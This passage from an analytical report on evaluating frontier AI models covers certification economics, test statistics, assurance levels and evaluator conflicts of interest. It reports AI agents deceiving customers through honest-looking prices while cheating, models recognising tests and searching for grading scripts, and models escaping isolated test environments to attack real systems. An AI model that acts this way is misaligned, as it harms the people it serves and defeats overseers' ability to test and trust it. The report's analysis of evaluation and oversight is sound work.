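This result suggests that a certificate may have little effect on a buyer who has no alternative to compare. It doesn't show that investors ignore useful certificates. Neither the certificate nor the proof gave any information about returns, each participant saw only one advisor, and the money was imaginary. An investor could reasonably believe the certificate and still invest the same amount.

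People may also understand a warning but fail to act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) analysed 2,610 people who used a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

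People may value a label more when it offers a guarantee. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let participants bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. Users of personalised AI bid more than theory predicted, though the average bid among all participants was close to the best bid. The paper suggests that the label's certainty may explain this, and that many real labels couldn't offer the same certainty. An evaluator that tests an AI model on a sample of cases can't offer such a guarantee.

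### How sellers can gain from inaccurate certificates

The studies above did not include sellers. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) let two sellers compete on price and asked whether the sellers would earn more if certificates were less accurate.

In theory, inaccurate certification has two opposite effects on prices. It makes a certificate less convincing, which lowers what a certified seller can charge. But it can also make two similar products look different, so their sellers compete less on price. Two sellers of equally good products with accurate certificates have to undercut each other, but if an error gives one of them a better certificate, that seller can charge more.

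In one example, each seller's product is worth 3 to buyers with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. Products cost nothing to make. Only sellers of good products buy certificates, and they publish only good results. A seller earns money only when it has a certificate to show and its rival doesn't. It then charges the difference between what buyers would pay for each product.

With accurate certificates, a seller has an advantage 22.2% of the time, and buyers will then pay 2 more for its product, so a seller earns 0.444 on average before paying for the certificate. Now suppose the certificate is accurate with probability 70% and otherwise shows a random result, so a good product gets a good result 90% of the time. A seller has an advantage slightly more often, 24% of the time. But buyers now know that a product without a certificate may be good, so they will pay only 1.67 more for a certified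 one, and a seller's average earnings fall to 0.400.

The ranking can reverse if buyers are loss averse, meaning they mind a disappointment more than they enjoy an equally large pleasant surprise. If they feel an extra unit of loss for every unit by which a product falls short of their expectations, they will pay less for the uncertain product without a certificate. The difference rises to 1.94 and the seller earns 0.467, more than with accurate certificates. Shapiro and Vu prove that if buyers care only about average quality, accurate certificates always earn sellers more.

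They then ran the market with 152 students in Vietnam. In each round, two sellers and two buyers met in a new random group. Quality was a random number from 50 to 100 in some sessions and from 80 to 100 in others, and only the seller knew it. Depending on the session, sellers were offered accurate certificates, inaccurate ones or none at all, and those who bought one chose whether to publish the result. Certificates cost 10 to 25 units, and the inaccurate ones had a 50% to 90% chance of being correct. Sellers without a published certificate could still make any claim about their product.

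| | No certificates | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality from 50 to 100** | | | |
| Average price | 70.9 | 63.6 | 75.3 |
| Seller's profit after fees | 48.8 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Buyer's gain | 9.5 | 16.8 | 4.5 |
| **Quality from 80 to 100** | | | |
| Average price | 55.7 | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| Seller's profit after fees | 49.2 | 45.8 | 64.1 |
| Buyer's gain | 39.3 | 36.2 | 15.3 |

When products were similar, sellers earned 40% more with inaccurate certificates than with accurate ones, and buyers gained less than half as much. Sellers saved on fees because they bought fewer inaccurate certificates, but they earned more even before fees were deducted. When quality varied more widely, prices were again higher with inaccurate certificates, but the difference in sellers' profits was not statistically significant. In both markets, sellers earned least with the worst certificates, which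 were accurate with probability 50%, and most with certificates that were accurate with probability 70%.

The large gain for sellers of similar products was found in a small sample, with only 12 students in the market with accurate certificates and 20 in the one with inaccurate certificates. Each made many decisions, but a few cautious or aggressive students could have shifted the averages. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Loss aversion fits the results, but sellers may also have been able to charge more because buyers disagreed about what an inaccurate certificate meant. The theory also predicts that sellers without certificates earn nothing, but the students selling without them earned about 49 units a round.

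When both sellers published accurate certificates, buyers made the best choice 87% of the time if quality varied widely and 98% if products were similar. Buyers also bought less often when sellers published nothing and quality might be poor. With quality from 50 to 100, they bought 79% of the time if certificates did not exist, but only 69% if sellers could have bought accurate ones and neither published a result. With quality from 80 to 100, where even the worst product was good, the lack of published results made little difference.

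When quality varied widely, accurate certificates also raised the average gain per buyer or seller from 29.1 to 34.3, but fees brought it back down to 29.7. An accurate evaluator can therefore improve what people buy and still leave buyers and sellers no better off overall if its tests cost too much.

### Seeing the service and guaranteeing the result

Certificates give buyers information about quality before they buy. Buyers of a credence good may also need protection afterwards, because they can't tell whether the seller did the right work. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) compared two such protections in markets where people or language models played experts and customers.

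Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the expert could tell which. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6. Experts set their prices first, and customers then chose an expert. An expert could cheat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, using the expensive one on a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

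Under the verifiability rule, customers could see which treatment they got, so the expert had to charge the price of that treatment. Under the liability rule, the expert had to solve the customer's problem but could still overcharge. For an AI service, verifiability might mean that the customer can check which model handled a request, and liability might mean that the provider is responsible for a wrong result.

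In theory, both rules should work. Under verifiability, an expert who earns the same profit on both treatments has no reason to choose the wrong one, so customers should look for prices that make the two profits equal. For example, if the treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, prices of 3 and 7 leave a profit of 1 on either.

Only liability reliably led more customers to approach an expert. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, played both roles, every customer approached an expert under liability, and none did under verifiability or with no rule. Among people, about two thirds of customers approached an expert when there was no rule. Verifiability made no difference, and liability raised the share to nearly 80%. People in the expert's role were fairly honest even with no rule. Roughly 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four customers, and this share was similar under all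 three arrangements.

Liability raised participation without making the experts honest. It prevented the worst kind of cheating, which is leaving a big problem unsolved, so customers found it worthwhile to enter. The AI experts still overcharged whenever they could, unless Erlei had instructed them to care about fairness. When people bought from AI experts with no extra training data, markets with liability achieved 84% of the possible gains, the same as markets between people. But the four customers together earned 7.6 instead of 10.1, and the four experts earned 12.4 instead of 5.2.

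Verifiability also let AI experts look honest through their prices. Erlei gave some of them data from the markets between people, and they copied the human practice of setting prices that earn the same profit on each treatment, in this case 4 and 8. They attracted as many customers as human experts did, but always gave the cheap treatment. Each group of four customers earned 4.8 in total, compared with 8.6 from human experts and 6.4 if all four had stayed out of the market. These prices were a useful sign of honesty among people, but stopped being one when a model could copy them without behaving the same way.

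Information about the expert's aims worked better. In another version, human experts could let the AI act for them and set its objective, such as maximising their own profit or the total earnings of both sides. With no other rule in place, telling customers the objective raised the share who approached an expert from 66% to 80%, and raised the gains from 52% to 74% of the possible total. The share of customers who chose a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. When every AI was self-interested, disclosing this reduced participation from 70% to 56%, which protected customers from a bad deal.

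That disclosure was always true because the experiment set the AI's instructions. An evaluator could also read a real model's instructions, but would still have to find out whether the model follows them. Even in this simple market, Claude didn't always follow its instructions. When Erlei told it to care only about fairness, it left about half of big problems unsolved under verifiability.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the markets between AI agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added versions that lasted 16 rounds. Every customer again entered the market when experts were liable. Over repeated rounds, customers entered even without liability, because experts cut their prices. But experts with no instruction to care about others kept cheating, and customers kept buying from them. The AI customers judged experts by their prices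 but mostly ignored whether those prices gave an expert a reason to cheat.

Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds reduced customers' total earnings from $160 to $55 when the experts were told to maximise their own profit. Customers would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated objective, earnings rose from $103 to $184. A busy market and a long record of past dealings may therefore be poor evidence that AI agents buying services for a company are getting good value. Newer models may do better, but a company can test this before it lets an agent spend money.

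### Professional buyers of frontier models

Unlike these participants, a company buying a frontier model (one of the most capable available) can employ specialists, run its own trials and spend months on a choice. The volunteers in the delegation experiment had about 25 minutes and earned pennies for each right answer. Those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly earned somewhat more. But professional buyers can also neglect evidence, as Ontario's procurement agency did when it gave accuracy 4% of the total score. Even after Erlei's comprehension questions screened out around 60% of recruits, the remaining customers were still misled by prices that only seemed honest.

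Labels affected which system people chose rather than how often they used AI, and the same probably holds for companies. Many will have decided to use a frontier model before they read an evaluation, so a report is more likely to change which developer they choose than to stop the purchase. This can still reward the safer developer, but it helps less if every available model has the same serious flaw, because the company may buy one anyway.

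The limits of an inaccurate test also apply to specialists, because those limits are arithmetic and don't depend on who reads the result. A specialist who saw only the accuracy labels in the worst market would still have picked a bad system three times out of four. The specialist's advantage would be knowing when to buy nothing or ask for another test.

Companies are likely to find it harder to learn from use when failures are rare. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, and still misjudged how many systems were bad. A company may never see a rare failure, so its staff would have only the evaluation to judge that risk.

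The products in the delegation experiment also differed far more than competing frontier models usually do. The bad systems did worse than a coin toss. A single test score captured much of the difference, whereas a frontier evaluation may cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, privacy and reliability, with no agreed way to combine the results. The Vietnamese market for similar products may be a better comparison in this respect. It suggests that developers of closely matched models could profit at their customers' expense from evaluations that exaggerate small differences.

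None of the experiments included an evaluator with something to gain from its findings. Computers produced the labels and certificates, and errors were random. In the experiments by Erlei and colleagues and by Shapiro and Vu, participants knew how often errors occurred. A company reading a real evaluation usually doesn't know the false-pass rate, and the errors may favour whoever paid for the test. The experiments also left out harm to third parties, which even a well-informed buyer may ignore.

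## How much an evaluator can establish about a frontier model

Even an honest evaluator sometimes passes a bad system. The earlier examples give a rate for this error, but nobody knows the rate for a frontier model. It depends on how closely the tests resemble real use, how many the evaluator runs, whether the model detects that it is being tested, and whether the developer has changed the system since testing.

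### Tests that differ from real use

Most evaluations give a model a set of questions or tasks and score its answers. Anthropic published advice on designing such tests in November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that scores can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. A common measure, the share of sensitive requests that a model refuses, can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would score well but leave a person in crisis without help. People usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth, and testers who send only one message will miss the failure.

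Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using other software, are harder to test because more things can vary. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about settings that weren't tested.

Evaluators are often short of time too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model but got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Rushed tests tend to miss dangerous abilities, because an evaluator that fails to get a model to do something may not have tried hard enough.

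### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an AI scribe makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one note in 10,000. It checks *n* notes and finds no such mistake. If the scribe's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be

chance of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

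For a rate of one in 10,000, the evaluator therefore needs 30,000 notes without a dangerous mistake. If a clinician takes five minutes to check each note against the recording, that is 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A single dangerous mistake would raise the requirement to about 47,000 notes. After a clean result, the vendor in the earlier example, with a thousand clinics, could still be making almost 500 dangerous mistakes a year. In Ontario's test, two flawless notes would have ruled out only failure rates above 78%.

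The number of trials also determines how strongly a pass indicates that a scribe is good. Suppose that 30% of scribes are bad, that a bad scribe makes a dangerous mistake in one note in 1,000 and a good one in one note in 10,000, and that a scribe passes if the evaluator finds no dangerous mistake.

| Notes checked | Good scribes that pass | Bad scribes that pass | Chance that a scribe with a pass is bad |
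|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 28% |
| 500 | 95% | 61% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 30,000 | 5% | Almost none | Almost zero |

A test on 100 notes is nearly worthless. A test on 30,000 catches almost every bad scribe, but it also fails 95% of the good ones because they make mistakes too. An evaluator can avoid failing good scribes by allowing a few mistakes, but must then check more notes to rule out the same failure rate.

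These figures assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases as real use. Both assumptions are optimistic, because evaluators usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose the 30,000 notes come from 300 recorded consultations, each processed 100 times, and the scribe fails only when a speaker with a certain accent names a certain drug. If none of the 300 recordings contains that combination, repeating them won't reveal the problem. In the extreme case where every repeat gives the same result as the first, the evaluator effectively has 300 trials and can rule out only failure rates above 1%.

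Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases in between:

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 notes count as about 2,750 independent notes, and the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 900.

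Average failure rates matter even less when somebody is attacking the system. An attacker can try different wordings until one works, then reuse it or share it with others. A wording that would almost never come up in a random test may therefore account for most of the harm.

### Models that recognise a test or know the answers

Running more trials doesn't solve the problem if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A model that had this ability and could deceive might appear harmless in tests and behave differently once people were using it. For example, if it recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in all of them, but misbehaved once in every 1,000 other cases, testers would see only one failure in 10,000 tests.

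In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive put models' awareness of being tested at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models. According to a summary of the talk (Hobbhahn, 2025), some models searched for the grading script during a test. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the awareness and less common when they induced it. This result is stronger evidence than the percentages because it indicates that awareness changes behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

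Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen is less pessimistic about what researchers can learn. He told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

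A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the answers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, built a set of tasks called HCAST to measure how well AI agents work. About 34% of these tasks have public solutions. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, those solutions are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. It is unclear how many of those tasks were in the smaller set that METR used for its benchmark. Known answers make a model look better to someone choosing a coding assistant, but in a test of hacking ability they make it look more dangerous.

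Tests of whether a model has the right aims have no margin of safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game these tests. She adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers can also mislead buyers by selecting which results to publish. If a company runs 20 tests and publishes only the 12 with good scores, an evaluator that confirms those 12 will report accurately but still give buyers the wrong impression.

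### How audit findings expire

Even a correct finding applies only to the system the evaluator examined. A developer can keep the same model but change its instructions, filters or tools, or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that such changes can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit list the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, do extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change at any time.

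A safeguard can also have a gap that the company hasn't noticed. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests or answers. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. Anyone who relied on the earlier assessment in those months was counting on protection that was partly missing.

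Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In 2026 several developers found that models had reached real computer systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. In one OpenAI test run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, the model was told it had no internet access when it did. Its fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked that website. Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. Reports on different developers therefore aren't always independent evidence, since one evaluator's mistake can affect all of them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends asking an evaluator whether it could tell which customers' results were affected if it found a faulty set-up three months later.

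### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach equally favourable conclusions from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
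|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of one system, switch safety filters on and off, see some internal documents and interview key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Feasible |
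| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months. The auditor has partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
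| AAL-3 (high) | Several years. The auditor has full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, and collusion among several parties | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

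The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, it largely accepts what the company tells it, and some other industries wouldn't call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor gathers most of its own evidence over several months and checks that the system it tests is the one customers use, but it still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the auditor can detect most concealment, but has to assume that its monitoring works. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced company that is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

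The paper recommends that all frontier developers undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced ones aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Its dates for those two levels are also guesses, and they depend on significant investment starting soon. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may be more optimistic about audits than outsiders, but the paper is clear about what the cheaper audits leave out. A buyer who sees only the word "audited" can't tell whether the auditor spent three weeks querying one system or several months inside the company.

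### Risks that arise before release

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer uses the model internally, often long before release. A model with harmful aims might, for instance, run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how it responds to warning signs. Third, a model that recognises the final test may behave well only during the test.

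An incident at OpenAI illustrates the first two reasons. According to SC Media, models escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the models took. Apollo points out that a test of the final model could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has been moving into evaluating models inside the companies that develop them, but a test still cannot prevent harm that happened before it began.

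Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never attempted this during internal use, and that monitoring would detect any reasoning of this kind. Tests of a finished model mainly help check the claim about its tendencies. An evaluator needs records from inside the company to check the claims about training and internal use. Such access is now in dispute. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that one safety group expects OpenAI's terms to leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion.

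A developer also has many systems besides the one it sells most widely, which may include research models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. An evaluator might correctly report that the main product is well controlled while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Or it might find that the public service is secure but never examine where the company stores the model. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the filters that made the product seem safe.

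Testing a model in isolation can also overstate its risk. A model that does alarming things on its own may pose little risk if the company has strong controls around it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a broader approach by assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, instead of testing one model before its release.

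### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer didn't intend. Its previous rating was "very low". To support the new rating, Anthropic claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much without being noticed. It also claimed that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

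Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion.

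The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

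An evaluator can find that a model poses a low risk without showing that its safeguards work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of being willing to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance of being able to, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the risk is 0.025%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being able to and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises 40-fold, to 1%. Evidence that the safeguards work might carry over to the new model, at least in part, but evidence that the old model was too weak to do much harm does not.

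METR's lack of confidence in the methods matters because a favourable result is weak evidence of safety if most dangerous models would also get one, as with the test that 80% of bad scribes passed. METR also based its best guess on the models' limited capabilities, so its judgement is stronger evidence than such a result. But evaluators have to check those capabilities again for every new model.

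Checking them is also getting harder. The blog post on Anthropic's report notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure how capable they are. METR had much deeper access when it examined this risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the review covers a different threat, it doesn't show what deeper access would have changed in October.

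### What a buyer can compare

Evaluators can give buyers useful comparisons of everyday reliability, but seldom of rare failures. A hospital choosing between two AI products can use findings about accuracy, the security of patient data and how often each product refuses harmless requests, provided the evaluator ran the same tests on both in conditions close to the hospital's own. Under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent trials of each product. Distinguishing one failure in 10,000 from two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials of each.

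Findings about catastrophic risk matter mostly to the public. If an AAL-1 auditor finds no evidence that a model helps with novel cyberattacks, that is good news for potential victims, but it won't help a hospital decide which model writes better clinical notes. Some subjects, such as security, matter to both the public and buyers. Buyers have a direct interest in whether a company protects their data, and anyone who could be harmed with a stolen model has an interest in whether the company can prevent its theft.

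METR's October conclusion also matters mainly to the public. Anthropic considers its customers' use of its models less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own internal use. The review covers only one developer, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a rival's model is more or less safe. And METR was reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities, whereas buyers usually want more capable models.

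The interests of buyers and the public are closer when a company lets AI agents act on its own network. An agent that exceeds its instructions may delete the company's files before it harms anyone else, so evidence about such behaviour, and about how well the seller's monitoring detects it, is relevant to the purchase. The company also needs to know that the agent it installs has the same model, permissions and filters as the one the evaluator tested. An AAL-2 auditor can check this for the developer's standard product, but the company would have to repeat the check after adding its own tools.

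## What happens when the evaluator depends on the developer

A well-designed test helps buyers only if the evaluator wants to find problems and is free to report them. An evaluator that depends on the developer for money, work or access may come to favor the developer in its findings. It can usually do this without lying, by choosing an easier test, ending the search a few days early, accepting the developer's explanation for a strange result, or describing a serious flaw as room for improvement. Each of these raises the false-pass rate, and buyers cannot detect them from the report.

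### How evaluators come to depend on developers

The most familiar cause of this dependence is repeat business. An evaluator that earns $300,000 from a developer this year hopes to earn it again next year. Both sides know that a harsh report makes this less likely, even if the developer makes no threats.

A developer can choose a lenient evaluator before any work begins. Suppose it asks three evaluators how they would test its model and hires the one with the least demanding plan. All three may be honest, but buyers will see results only from that test. If developers keep choosing this way, strict evaluators will lose work, and some will relax their standards to win it back.

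Some evaluators also sell advice, which can be worth more to them than the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, studied firms in Gujarat, India, that audit factories' pollution and also work as environmental consultants. Factories paid about 23,000 rupees for an annual audit, while those that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 on average. An auditor that annoys a client may therefore lose more than the audit fee. An AI evaluator that advises on safeguards and later tests them is also partly judging its own work.

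Owning shares in the developer creates a conflict of interest even if the evaluator never works for the developer again. If the evaluator holds $2 million of the developer's stock and a bad report would lower the price by 5%, publishing the report costs the evaluator $100,000. Future jobs can create a similar conflict for individual staff, since a tester who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason to impress its managers.

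Friendship and loyalty can bias people who have no money at stake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and co-authors suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Such auditors may sincerely believe their own reports.

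An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer to give it access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A charity's grant can replace a lost fee, but only the developer can provide access to its internal records. Even so, METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report, although Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. This is evidence that dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator, but outsiders can't know how many other reviews were toned down or never published.

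Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, that standard contract terms prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. These rules address conflicts of interest arising from fees, shares and jobs better than those arising from friendship or the need for access.

### When a good reputation is worth more than a bribe

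An evaluator also needs buyers to believe it, which gives it a reason to resist pressure from developers. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) analyzes when this reason is strong enough, using a model in which vendors come to a certifier one after another. Suppose the vendors sell AI scribes worth between $0 and $100,000 to buyers, with every value equally likely and known only to the vendor. An honest certifier measures the value exactly and publishes it for a fee of $25,000. Vendors with products worth at least $50,000 pay the fee. The rest sell uncertified for $25,000, the average value of their products. If testing costs nothing, the certifier earns an average of $12,500 per vendor, because half of them pay.

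Now suppose a vendor with a poor product wants a certificate that values it at $100,000. Without the certificate, the product would sell for $25,000, so the vendor can offer a bribe of up to $75,000. Buyers learn that the certificate was false when they use the product, and they never trust the certifier again. The largest possible bribe equals the certifier's honest profit from six vendors. If one vendor arrives each year, the certifier will refuse the bribe as long as it discounts future income by less than a sixth (16.7%) a year.

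A certifier with more customers has more to lose, while the largest bribe any one vendor can offer stays the same. Strausz concludes that one certifier serving the whole market is easier to keep honest than several that share it. Higher fees can also help, even when they exceed the level that earns the certifier the most. At a fee of $29,000, uncertified products also sell for $29,000, so a vendor gains less by cheating, and the largest bribe falls to the certifier's profit from about 5.8 vendors. Pollrich and Wagner add in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by publishing less precise information.

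Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate after using the product. Buyers of AI often won't, or not for years. The condition then needs two more terms, the chance that the false pass ever comes to light and the number of years (*T*) until it does. If *r* is the rate at which the evaluator discounts future income, and exposure would end its business for good, then

expected loss from a false pass = chance of exposure × (yearly profit / *r*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

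The evaluator has a financial reason to stay honest while this loss is larger than its gain from the false pass.

Suppose an evaluator makes $100,000 a year from each client and discounts future income by 10% a year. To avoid delaying a launch, a developer offers the evaluator extra work worth $1.5 million in return for a favourable report.

| Clients | Chance of exposure | Years until exposure | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
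|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | $10 million | Yes |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | $3.9 million | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | $1 million | No |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | $1 million | No |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | $390,000 | No |

The developer may not even need to offer extra work. If it would leave after a bad report, the evaluator loses that client's share of its profits by being honest. If it gives a false pass, it risks all its profits, but only with some probability. With no delay before exposure, honesty therefore pays only if

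chance of exposure > the client's share of the evaluator's profits

An evaluator with ten equal clients has a financial reason to report a flaw only if the chance of being exposed for hiding it is above 10%, or above 25% if it has four clients. If exposure takes ten years, these thresholds rise to 26% and 65%. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because there are few developers to work for. If a flaw would cause a visible failure about once in 50 years, and the developer replaces the model after one year, the chance of exposure is only 2%, so the evaluator would need more than 50 equal clients to have the same reason to report it.

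Buyers may not blame the evaluator even after a system fails. Honest evaluators pass some bad systems by mistake, so a single false pass doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Strausz notes that this uncertainty calls for a more complicated model.

The formula also leaves out conscience, fines and lawsuits, which make cheating less attractive. An evaluator may be able to replace a client that leaves. Charities that fund an evaluator would probably also stop after a scandal, so their funding gives it more to lose from a scandal and no reason to please developers.

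### Choosing the most favourable rating

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default, face a similar choice. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which the company issuing a bond sees its proposed rating first and pays only if it decides to publish it. In the model, only bad bonds can default, so if a bond with an inflated rating defaults, investors can tell that the agency lied, and they ignore its ratings from then on.

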